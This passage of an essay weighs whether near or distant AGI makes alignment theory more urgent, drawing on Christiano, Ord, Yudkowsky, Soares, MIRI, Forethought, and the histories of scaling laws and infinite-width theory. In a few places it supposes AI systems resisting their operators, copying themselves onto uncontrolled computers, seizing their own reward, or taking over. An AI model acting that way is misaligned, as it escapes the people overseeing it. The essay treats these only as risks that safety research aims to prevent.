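where q is the probability that AGI resembles current machine learning, a is the chance that the theory applies if it does, and b is the chance if it doesn't. Dewey thought a was small and b larger. To take some invented numbers, let a be 5 per cent and b 40 per cent. If AGI is near and q is 80 per cent, the theory has a 12 per cent chance of applying. If AGI is far off and q is only 30 per cent, the chance is about 30 per cent.

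This runs against the claim that theory is pointless while AGI is far away. Anyone who cites Dewey's 10 per cent and expects AGI to take a long time should raise that figure. But the increase depends on b, and Dewey said he didn't know how to get much evidence about b. He gave the theory a better chance with unfamiliar systems partly because nobody could yet show that it would fail on them.

Nate Soares of MIRI replied that any AI reasoning about the real world, whatever its design, will have to estimate consequences that it has no time to work out. He also argued that early design choices that seem small can do lasting harm. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and decades later this was still a major cause of security holes. If he is right, theory is most valuable before designers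 settle on an approach, and it is easier to develop it in time while AGI is far away.

### What can anyone know about a distant AGI?

In 2016, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, disputed the premise that nobody knows what AGI will be. He defined "prosaic AGI" as AGI built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works, by scaling up and refining known methods. He thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance of this. In that case, researchers already know roughly what they are dealing with and can start on alignment now. If they try and can't make progress, that is a warning, because having the finished system might not help much either.

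He also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing which design will win. Suppose the right method of alignment depends entirely on the design, and the most likely design has probability p. Researchers who work on that design today have a chance p of doing something useful. Researchers who wait will know which design to work on, so an hour of their work is at most 1/p times as valuable. If the most likely design has a 40 per cent chance, that is 2.5 times. Researchers who start now would expect to waste more than nine-tenths of their effort only if the most likely design had less than a 10 per cent chance.

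This works only if the right design is already on the list. Ng and Hanson both thought human-level AI was much further off than that, and Ng expected it to need ideas nobody had yet. If so, each design on today's list would have a tiny probability of being the right one, and 1/p would be enormous.

The record so far favours Christiano. Deep learning still dominates ten years later, so someone who chose it in 2016 picked the right family of methods for at least a decade. People who chose earlier did worse. Early alignment research mostly assumed symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, or older kinds of machine learning, and later researchers had to restate the problems for deep learning. In 2016 MIRI hedged by adding a second research programme, presented in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, for the case where AGI resembles existing machine learning.

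Researchers still disagree about whether AGI will need a breakthrough, so nobody knows what it will be. But a researcher with a few plausible candidates can do useful work on the best of them. The uncertainty is a reason to consider rigorous theory pointless only for people who think every current candidate is almost certainly wrong.

### Is it better to leave the work to later researchers?

The philosopher Toby Ord considered this question in 2014, for work on any risk that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He described one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early:

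- Nearsightedness is the reason to wait. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will be like. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that other people would have done the same work anyway.
- Course setting means finding out whether a whole effort is going in the wrong direction. A correction saves more work if it comes early.
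- Self-improvement means gaining skills or making an organisation run better. People who do this early can use the benefits for longer.
- Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money invested at a few per cent a year pays for twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early on might produce a hundred hours later.
- Serial depth is the source of serial research time. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

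Ord's overall view is closer to the sceptics' than one might expect. He assumed AGI was 25 to 35 years away, and thought specific research done then could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He was also less sure about serial depth than about the other effects. He recommended spending the early years on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and doing most of the direct research later.

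Still, he made exceptions for early research that wins academic respect for the field or shows whether a risk is real, and some theory fits these exceptions. A proof that a popular approach to alignment cannot work would be course setting, since it would save other people years of work. One reader added that a field needs some real research to attract researchers, because people who only talk about research attract others who like to talk.

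The idea that later work is more productive also comes up in debates about whether to slow AI down. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that if safety work is most productive just before people build a dangerous system, they might do best to get as close as possible to building one and then stop.

Later researchers will know more about AI. Karnofsky was right that they would have more to experiment on, since today's language models didn't exist in 2013. But what they learn may mislead them. Alexander argued that a design could work well in a system as intelligent as a dog or a person and fail in a much more intelligent one, because only that system would be clever enough to take control of its own reward. At the 2013 meeting, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, similarly argued that a thousand successful trials are good evidence about the next trial if the conditions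 stay the same, but that an AI changes the conditions when it becomes far more powerful. Experiments on weak systems can't settle how a far more powerful one will behave, so later researchers will need theory as well as experiments.

The premise about later researchers is therefore mostly true, but it only shows that people should do more of the work later. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* makes this argument, and Hanson's own figure of ten to a hundred researchers is compatible with it.

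### Does distance give theory time?

Some people argue instead that a distant AGI is the strongest reason to work on theory, because theory takes so long. Shannon proved in 1948 that messages could be sent almost without error at rates up to a certain limit, but he didn't show engineers a practical way to do it. They got close to the limit only in 1993, with turbo codes. A forum reply gives the example of AGI taking N years and making it safe taking N + 5. In that case, people who start the safety work today would finish five years after AGI arrives, and each year they wait would add another year to the gap.

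Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is another reason to start. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, concludes that, other things being equal, people should prefer earlier work because they don't know when they will have to face each risk. Work that is ready in 2040 is useful whether AGI comes in 2045 or 2080, but work that is ready in 2060 helps only if AGI comes in 2080.

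The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. Suppose a theory takes twenty years of sequential work. On these forecasts, researchers who start in 2026 have about a 67 per cent chance of finishing before AGI arrives, and those who start in 2036 have about a 52 per cent chance. Waiting is still the better choice if ten more years of knowledge make the theory at least about 1.3 times (67 divided by 52) as likely to fit AGI.

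For theory about a particular design, ten years of progress could easily improve the odds by more than that, and Ord's factor of ten would clearly favor waiting. For theory like Turing's, which doesn't depend on the design, the extra knowledge improves the odds much less, and researchers lose by waiting. They can also start now and change direction in 2036, keeping whatever results still hold.

The case for starting early is weaker if AGI is extremely far away. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records his view that many problems about algorithms are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. If that holds for alignment and AGI is 300 years away, researchers could wait two centuries and still have time. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a safety researcher agrees that the work would not be important if AI were 500 years away and another transforming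 technology, such as software copies of human brains, were due in 20 years. Very few published forecasts put AGI anywhere near that far away.

Theoretical results are also easier to act on while AGI is far away. Suppose theorists show that one approach to AGI leads to systems nobody can control. If that approach is still decades from working, companies can switch to another without giving up much. But as the reply to Hanson points out, once someone has posted working code online, it would be very hard to get the whole world to agree not to run it.

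## Does a near AGI make theory more urgent, or leave it too late?

Some people who expect AGI within about ten years think researchers should hurry to develop theory, because people will soon depend on systems that nobody understands. Others see the same danger but think theorists have already run out of time.

### The case for urgency

If AGI arrives in 2030 instead of 2060, theorists have thirty fewer years to work on safety, and any harm from their failure comes thirty years sooner.

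Theory arriving late would matter less if people could learn from a first failure, as engineers usually do. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and airlines fix their other planes. But if an AI could resist its operators, or copy itself onto computers they don't control, people might not get a second attempt.

Testing cannot fully make up for this. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. But that figure holds only while conditions stay the same, and no laboratory can safely put an AI in a situation where it really could seize power. People would need some other way to predict what it would do there, and theory can sometimes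 supply one, as when Newton's mechanics let engineers calculate a route to the Moon before anyone had flown it.

A near AGI would also probably descend from today's neural networks, so theorists can check assumptions against working systems that they could only guess at a decade ago. But this is at least as good a reason to run experiments, because anyone with access to a model can test it today. It also favours theory about neural networks over theory about ideal agents, which Dewey thought less likely to apply if AGI resembled existing machine learning.

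Jacob Coxon made a recent version of the argument when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He asked researchers at AI companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind" (Fortune, 2026). He wanted them to call for different conditions rather than to work on theory, which suggests he doubted the understanding would come in time at the present pace.

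### Waiting for a clear sign

Some people would rather wait for a clear sign that AGI is close before starting work on AGI safety. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that they will wait too long. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time.

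Yudkowsky thinks that the students who were with others were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving socially acceptable because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. Impressive results would be the smoke, but experts could always argue about what they meant.

He uses historical examples to argue that even the inventors of a technology can fail to see how close it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he supervised the first one. People outside such projects know even less about how close the projects are to success.

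Yudkowsky also described a conference panel whose members agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other suggested a score of 80 to 90 per cent on a test of common sense in which the AI has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that people who could barely name a limit two years ahead had no basis for confidence about the next few decades.

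The Wright and Fermi stories are a selected sample. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when the answer really was fifty years. So the stories show that a feeling of distance is poor evidence, and AGI could be nearer or further away than it feels. One reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up.

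Nine years later, the prediction looks largely right. Yudkowsky imagined that a flood of striking results would lead some sceptics to say AGI was perhaps ten or fifteen years away, while others still disagreed. AI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, yet the LEAP experts' headline median that spring was still 2050. Public alarm rose sharply in September, but new evidence may not have been the main cause. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people had been saying much the same as Coxon for years.

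The essay gives people a reason to start before they feel sure, which matters most for work that takes a long time. But it does not show whether they have enough time to finish.

### Theory before aiming

*The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky that MIRI published in 2018, explains why he thought theory had to come first. It is set in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso, a sceptic, says the pilot can steer along the way.

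Beth's institute is trying to work out how fast an ideal cannon must fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will fire a real spacecraft out of a cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The cannonball problem stands for MIRI's simplified puzzles about ideal agents, which critics had dismissed as largely irrelevant to real AI.

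The dialogue also makes three more specific claims about AI:

- Steering may fail when it matters most. Beth suspects that the fins which turn an aeroplane will stop working high above the Earth, so a pilot on a badly wrong course could not turn back.
- Precision lets people find mistakes. If a plan is vague, its inventor can answer every objection with "my rocket won't do that", and nobody learns anything.
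- Theory is supposed to take the chance of success from about zero to something above zero. Beth does not expect a proof to make success certain. Even an idea that seems thoroughly solid would get perhaps 85 per cent from her, under the best conditions.

The dialogue illustrates Yudkowsky's view but gives little evidence for it, since a reader could accept everything Beth says about rockets and still doubt that AI is like them. Alfonso could also reply that people would discover the problem when the first flights failed and develop the mathematics then. That approach can work for AI only if the first failures are small enough to survive.

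The comparison also assumes that an AI will miss by default, as a rocket does. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) mentions a reason to doubt this. Developers first train today's AI on human writing, which gives it a deep understanding of human values and may make it fairly easy to train it to act on them. An AI that had learned only by winning strategy games would be much harder to align. If that is right, a near AGI is safer than a later one might be, and aligning it may need less theory than Beth thinks. But an AI can understand people's values without sharing them, and whether training reliably makes it share them is still an open question.

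### Serial and parallel research

Nate Soares agrees with Yudkowsky about the need for theory but is pessimistic about the time it takes. He distinguishes work that many people can share out from work that needs serial research time. In an illustration with invented numbers, he supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work:

- 900 person-years divide into separate pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years.
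- The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years of serial research time. Four people would need 25 years for these, and so would four hundred.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for this project. Suppose AI researchers then make a discovery that brings AGI two years closer, and the better AI lets safety researchers finish all 900 person-years of the shareable work. Soares says the project still fails, because only 24 years remain for the four long problems.

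He was answering people who work on more powerful AI partly because they think alignment research will go better with an advanced system to study. In his view, they make some progress on work that is easy to divide among many people, but lose years that nobody can replace.

Soares thinks thousands of people can do most of the work of observing how AI systems behave at the same time. He thinks theory mainly has to be done in sequence, because it depends on finding the right concepts. His examples are mathematical analysis and quantum physics, where he thinks a generation of researchers often had to grow up with a flawed framework before some of them understood it well enough to replace it. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years would not be enough, however many researchers worked on it.

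Some of the newcomers that optimists predicted have begun to arrive. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes academics who met warnings about AI with incredulous stares a year earlier and now ask what they should do. Some senior researchers have left for the leading AI companies. In *AI chased me from academia*, another researcher describes moving to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory. By Soares's account, people like this greatly speed up the shareable work but barely speed up the serial work.

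But nobody has measured how much of alignment theory must be done serially. The 25 years in Soares's illustration is a guess, and he says his real model is more complicated. Some fields needed a generation, as his historical cases show, but others moved faster. His argument would also be weaker if AI could shorten the serial steps.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI has changed direction several times. Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he believed greater intelligence would bring better morals. He decided that this belief was wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, and from 2017 on a new programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had largely failed.

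By late 2021, Yudkowsky thought that once one group could build AGI, others would be able to within three months to two years. Even a careful leader would therefore have at most about two years to align its system before a less careful group ran its own. He thought alignment was too hard to finish in that time without some kind of miracle.

MIRI (2024) then announced that it would prioritize policy and communication. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It had a little more hope for public discussion, because politicians and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously in 2023 than it expected. An international agreement to stop AI development now seemed less unlikely to it than a technical solution in time. MIRI (2024) later said its goal was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development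 worldwide.

The dates when MIRI's researchers expected AGI explain much of this. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of them, the median estimate was nine years away, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, and one researcher said 52. If the median is right and the work needs something like Soares's 25 serial years, it will not be finished in time.

MIRI also changed strategy for reasons other than the date. Yudkowsky and Soares both thought that people should not attempt to align superintelligence with their present mental abilities. They preferred that people first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then let the smarter people do the work. MIRI's research had also gone badly. Its change of strategy therefore reflected how hard it found alignment as well as how near it thought AGI was. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 but considers alignment easier than MIRI did has less reason to follow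 it.

Lisa Thiergart disagreed while working at MIRI. She accepted that campaigning could help for a while but thought MIRI could offer more through research in the longer run. She wanted it to do more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and to draw on its agent foundations experience to develop theoretical frameworks. This would give theory a smaller task than solving alignment, and an earlier deadline.

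One reader of the announcement thought the problem might be solved within ten years, perhaps much sooner. By the reader's count, only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to it, and many of them shared the same assumptions. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light. Progress was rapid after Einstein dropped the assumption of absolute rest. The reader also cited Newton and Darwin.

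These cases partly support Soares. Darwin thought of natural selection in 1838 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Einstein needed about eight years to get from his first idea about gravity to general relativity. Breakthroughs that looked sudden to outsiders often followed many years of one person's work. Still, eight years is much less than 25, and too few people have worked on the problem to show that it takes decades.

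By the end of 2025 MIRI had about seven people on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a governance team that was drafting an international agreement. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. It budgeted about $8 million for 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, and MIRI (2025) says that governance work makes up much of that research. In June 2026 it launched AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026). MIRI's updates page lists more recent publications, including memos on China's attitude to AI governance and on AI agents that could operate outside human control.

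In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's. So they still think better understanding is necessary, but they have given up on getting it before AGI unless governments stop the race.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, replied to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They object that no observation could count against such a story. The objection is fair for part of the story, but both sides face the same difficulty, since good behaviour in weaker systems can neither refute the prediction nor show that stronger systems will be safe. A theory that made checkable predictions about today's models and also covered stronger ones would help settle the matter.

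### Does effort count most if AGI is near?

People often argue that they should plan for an early AGI even if they think a later one is more likely, because their work would make more difference if AGI came early. Fewer people would have prepared, and the risk of an AI takeover would be higher. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, thinks this argument leaves out too much.

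It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research, the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each one it asks how much good a person's work would do if that date were correct. It calls this "leverage" and leaves out how likely each date is. The value of work against an AI takeover is then

leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

Discussions of timelines usually consider only the first factor. Two of Forethought's researchers tried to estimate the second by multiplying four probabilities. These are the chances that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe ruins civilisation, that enough of the people in charge have good values, and that society then avoids major errors in working out and acting on those values. For 2027 one researcher gave

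0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21

and for 2035

0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.27

The other researcher estimated 0.044 and 0.068. The two researchers' absolute figures differ about fivefold, but the ratios are similar. Both researchers value the future more if the date is 2035 rather than 2027, by a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. So work aimed at 2027 has higher leverage only if it can reduce takeover risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as work aimed at 2035. Both rated 2045 lower than 2035, mainly because they expect China to have more influence by then.

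Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately probably clear this bar and should plan for the early date. Funders probably don't, since it is hard to spend very large sums well in a year or two. Extra time also lets a community grow. If its resources increase by 10 to 25 per cent a year, as Forethought says the effective altruism movement's have, they would be two to six times as large after eight more years. For work on making the future better once people have avoided a takeover, Forethought tentatively favours planning for 2045.

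The researchers admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, and they care more about the method than the result. They don't assess theory separately, but they say that detailed plans based on existing techniques are most valuable if AGI is near, while new research programmes and training new researchers need longer. By that reasoning, a theorist who starts a ten-year project should mostly plan for the later dates, even if their own median estimate for AGI is 2030. Forethought adds that some work for the later dates has to begin now.

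### A worked example

The value of a theory project can be written as

V = P × A × B + R

P is the chance that researchers finish before AGI arrives, A is the chance that the theory applies to the AGI that people build, B is the benefit if both happen, and R is the value of partial results.

Take projects that start at the end of 2026 and need three, seven and twenty years of serial work. The latest Metaculus forecast, with its median of November 2030, can stand for a near AGI. LEAP's expert forecast, with an overall chance of 40 per cent by 2050, can stand for a far one. Drawing straight lines between each forecast's quartiles, after multiplying LEAP's by 0.8 as before, gives the chance that each project finishes in time:

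| Serial time needed | Finished by the end of | Chance on Metaculus dates | Chance on LEAP dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2029 | 58% | 95% |
| 7 years | 2033 | 37% | 89% |
| 20 years | 2046 | 10% | 67% |

The 10 per cent is a guess, because the Metaculus quartiles end in 2036. Faster forecasts leave even less time for theory. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, which would leave even the three-year project unfinished.

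On P alone, a near AGI is always bad for theory. But it can raise A. The following values of A are assumptions chosen for illustration. Suppose that theory about today's neural networks has a 50 per cent chance of applying if AGI is near and 15 per cent if it is far. For general theory about ideal agents, use the 12 and 30 per cent from the earlier illustration of Dewey's doubts. Set B at 100 and ignore partial results for now:

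| Serial time needed | Networks, near AGI | Networks, far AGI | Ideal agents, near AGI | Ideal agents, far AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 29 | 14 | 7 | 29 |
| 7 years | 18 | 13 | 4 | 27 |
| 20 years | 5 | 10 | 1 | 20 |

On these assumptions, a near AGI doubles the value of a three-year project about neural networks and halves the value of a twenty-year one. A project of about ten years has the same value whether or not AGI is near. General theory about ideal agents is worth less if AGI is near, however long the project.

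A near AGI might also raise B, because other safety work would be less advanced and theory would have less competition. But B would have to be four times as large to make the three-year project on ideal agents worthwhile, and about seventeen times as large for the twenty-year one.

The formula treats A as fixed, but A depends on when AGI arrives. On the Metaculus dates, a twenty-year project finishes in time only if AGI comes after 2046, and the systems may look quite different by then. If the theory has a 15 per cent chance of applying to such a late system, the 5 in the table falls to 1.5.

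Partial results can make up for much of this. Suppose an unfinished theory of neural networks is worth a fifth as much as a finished one. AGI arrives before the twenty years are up in nine cases out of ten, usually early enough to resemble today's systems. Partial results then add 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9, for a total of 10.5. The same project is worth about 11 on the LEAP dates. So if AGI is near, nearly all the value of a long project comes from what researchers learn on the way, and they should prefer projects that produce something usable every year or two.

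A project's value is also different from how much value it loses if postponed. Putting off the three-year project for a year lowers its chance of finishing from 58 per cent to just under 50 on the Metaculus dates, a loss of about 15 per cent of its value. On the LEAP dates, the loss is less than 2 per cent. The seven-year project loses 11 per cent on the Metaculus dates. A near AGI can therefore make a project both less valuable and more urgent, so people who say "urgent" and people who say "too late" may be describing the same project.

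A halt to AI development would change P directly. If governments delayed AGI by ten years and the whole Metaculus forecast moved with it, the seven-year project would almost certainly finish in time, and the twenty-year project's chance of doing so would rise from 10 to 25 per cent. That would help only if someone did the research. A commenter on a newsletter from MIRI (2024) argued that the benefit of a pause comes from using the extra time for something in particular, and asked why MIRI would not want to sponsor research on the problems it thinks need solving. Another commenter replied that MIRI still sponsors some.

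## Has theory guided the building of AI so far?

The worked example had to assume some chance that a theory would apply to the systems people build, and the history of deep learning gives some evidence of how large that chance is. Engineers have used a few theoretical results to train very large models, but most of their daily work relies little on theory.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 the Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted the Test of Time award at NIPS, the field's leading conference. According to Synced (2017), an AI news site, he told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy", meaning that researchers had methods that worked but couldn't explain why.

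In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called this insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone could explain them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. Theorists prefer simple problems, he wrote, and have little reason to study a complicated one until it matters in practice. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, since researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, largely because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good solution, even though in practice it did.

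"Almost always" is too strong. LeCun's list includes the computer, which he says came before computer science, but Turing's theory of the universal machine came before the computer. Radio also came from theory. Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them in a laboratory.

Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, said that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would teach newcomers what experts had learned from years of practice. Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, added that they had used "alchemy" to describe a method that gets practical results, not as an insult. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* reports Rahimi's view that alchemy is fine for a photo-sharing service but that AI had become too important to society for such a slapdash approach. In 2018 he and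 several colleagues proposed remedies, such as removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which ones it needs.

LeCun defended the freedom to invent methods before anyone understands them, while Rahimi worried about people relying on such methods. Later events supported LeCun's position on invention, because companies built today's language models without being able to explain how they work.

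### Scaling laws

The theory that builders have used most began as a set of measurements. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that if a model had plenty of data and training time, its error L depended on its number of parameters N in a simple way:

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

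They fitted the constant N_c to the results. Each doubling of N multiplies the error by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. They found similar laws for data (exponent 0.095) and computing power (exponent 0.05). The shape of the network hardly mattered.

An engineer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between training a larger model and training on more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in computing power to make the model larger. With ten times the computing power, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and train on only 1.8 times as much text. Companies roughly followed this advice, and for two years they built ever larger models, nearly all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

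Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that the advice was wrong. They found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times as large.

They blamed the mistake partly on how Kaplan and colleagues had measured short runs. Engineers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network, toward the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for the same long duration, then treated the error partway through as the result of a shorter run. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own learning-rate schedules, so the best amount of data seemed to grow only slowly with the computing budget. Many of the 2020 models were also tiny, with fewer than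 100 million parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula that Epoch AI later used to estimate the cost of transformative AI:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget a 1 per cent increase in the parameters N means a 1 per cent cut in the training tokens D. The best split is the point at which such a swap no longer helps:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was far from this point. With the constants from Epoch AI's Direct Approach, its error exceeded the minimum E by about 0.29, of which 0.039 came from its limited size and 0.251 from its limited data. Training a model a quarter of Gopher's size on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about the same computing power, but its error exceeds E by about 0.23, with 0.063 from limited size and 0.163 from limited data.

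Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model and called it Chinchilla. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, scoring more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Because it was smaller, it also took much less compute to run.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
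| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Engineers turned this result into a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains where such a rule comes from. If α and β are equal, the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/α) for any budget. This ratio is very sensitive to the constants. With α = 0.35, it is 20 when B is 2.85 times A and 14 when B is 2.5 times A. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups have confirmed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, but that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text.

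Some developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they accept a less efficient training run to get a small model that is cheap to run.

OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast the result of a single very expensive training run. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), tuning a model of that size by trial and error was not feasible. Its engineers instead fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is a model's error in predicting text and C is the computing power used to train it, to models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they predicted its final error without using any results from the run, and the prediction was very accurate. They could not use it to predict which new skills GPT-4 would have, because it covered only the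 error in predicting text.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares scaling laws to Kepler's laws, which astronomers used for decades before Newton explained them. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in scaling laws from a description of the network and its data. Such a theory might have exposed the 2020 mistake sooner, but without one, researchers needed more experiments to find it.

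### Infinite-width theory

Before training a network, engineers have to choose settings such as the learning rate and the size of the random numbers the network starts with. They would normally try many combinations, but that is too expensive for a model with billions of parameters, and copying the settings from a small model often fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a simple image classifier at several widths (the number of units in each layer). The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. At the smallest network's best rate, the largest network performed terribly or its training broke down.

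Yang and colleagues use a fact about random sums to explain the problem. If n independent random numbers average zero and have a typical size of 1, their sum has a typical size of √n. Someone could multiply the sum by a number c to bring it to a particular size, but the best c for 100 numbers is ten times too large for 10,000. If they instead write c as α/√n and adjust α, the best α is nearly the same for every large n.

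A network has the same problem, except that each kind of layer needs its own correction. Take a very simple network with n hidden units and two sets of weights, U and V:

f(x) = (V₁U₁ + … + VₙUₙ) x

In the standard set-up for a network of width n, each U starts with a typical size of 1 and each V with 1/√n. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the training example. Multiplying out the new weights gives a term θ(U₁² + … + Uₙ²), which is about θn. The same step therefore changes the output by about 100θ in a network of width 100 and by 10,000θ in one of width 10,000.

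Engineers can lower the learning rate for wide networks, but this harms the parts that don't need a lower rate. In a language model, for example, the numbers that represent each word change by the same amount per step at a given learning rate, whatever the network's width, so a much lower rate leaves them barely trained.

The solution, called maximal update parametrisation, uses a separate rule for each kind of layer. In the simple network, V starts with a typical size of 1/n and has a learning rate of 1/n, while U has a learning rate of n. The troublesome term becomes θ × (1/n) × n = θ. The matching term from V is θ × n × n × (1/n²), which is also θ. The output now changes by about 2θ at any width, so an engineer can expect the best settings for a narrow network to work well for a wide one.

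These rules came from studying networks of infinite width, which are easier to analyse, much as physicists derive the behaviour of a gas by imagining infinitely many particles. Simon and colleagues describe the version that theorists worked out around 2018 as a false start. In it, the network's internal representations barely change during training, so it leaves out feature learning, which most tasks need. Yang and Hu showed in 2021 that every sensible way of scaling up the width leads either to this limit or to one in which features do change. The new rules produce the second.

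Yang and colleagues then tested how much computation the rules could save on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, using a tenth of the normal number of training steps, so the whole search took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. The settings they chose beat a carefully tuned baseline. When they copied settings from the small model without the new rules, training broke down.

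They also tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters by experimenting on a model 168 times smaller. The search used 7 per cent as much computation as the final training run. The tuned model beat the published model of the same size and roughly matched one twice as large. But it also handled word positions differently and did its arithmetic at higher precision, which may have affected the comparison, so the BERT result is better evidence for the method.

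Developers have since widely adopted the approach, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) counts it among the notable achievements of deep learning theory. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that later large experiments confirmed that the approach works but found that some network designs interfere with it. The approach's mathematical basis is still incomplete. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that settings transfer across widths appeared only in 2026 and covers a simplified, purely linear network.

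The method is useful only if the best settings stop changing at a small width while the network's performance keeps improving with size. Experiments show that this happens, but Yang and colleagues pointed out that the theory of infinite width doesn't explain why, and they could not explain it themselves.

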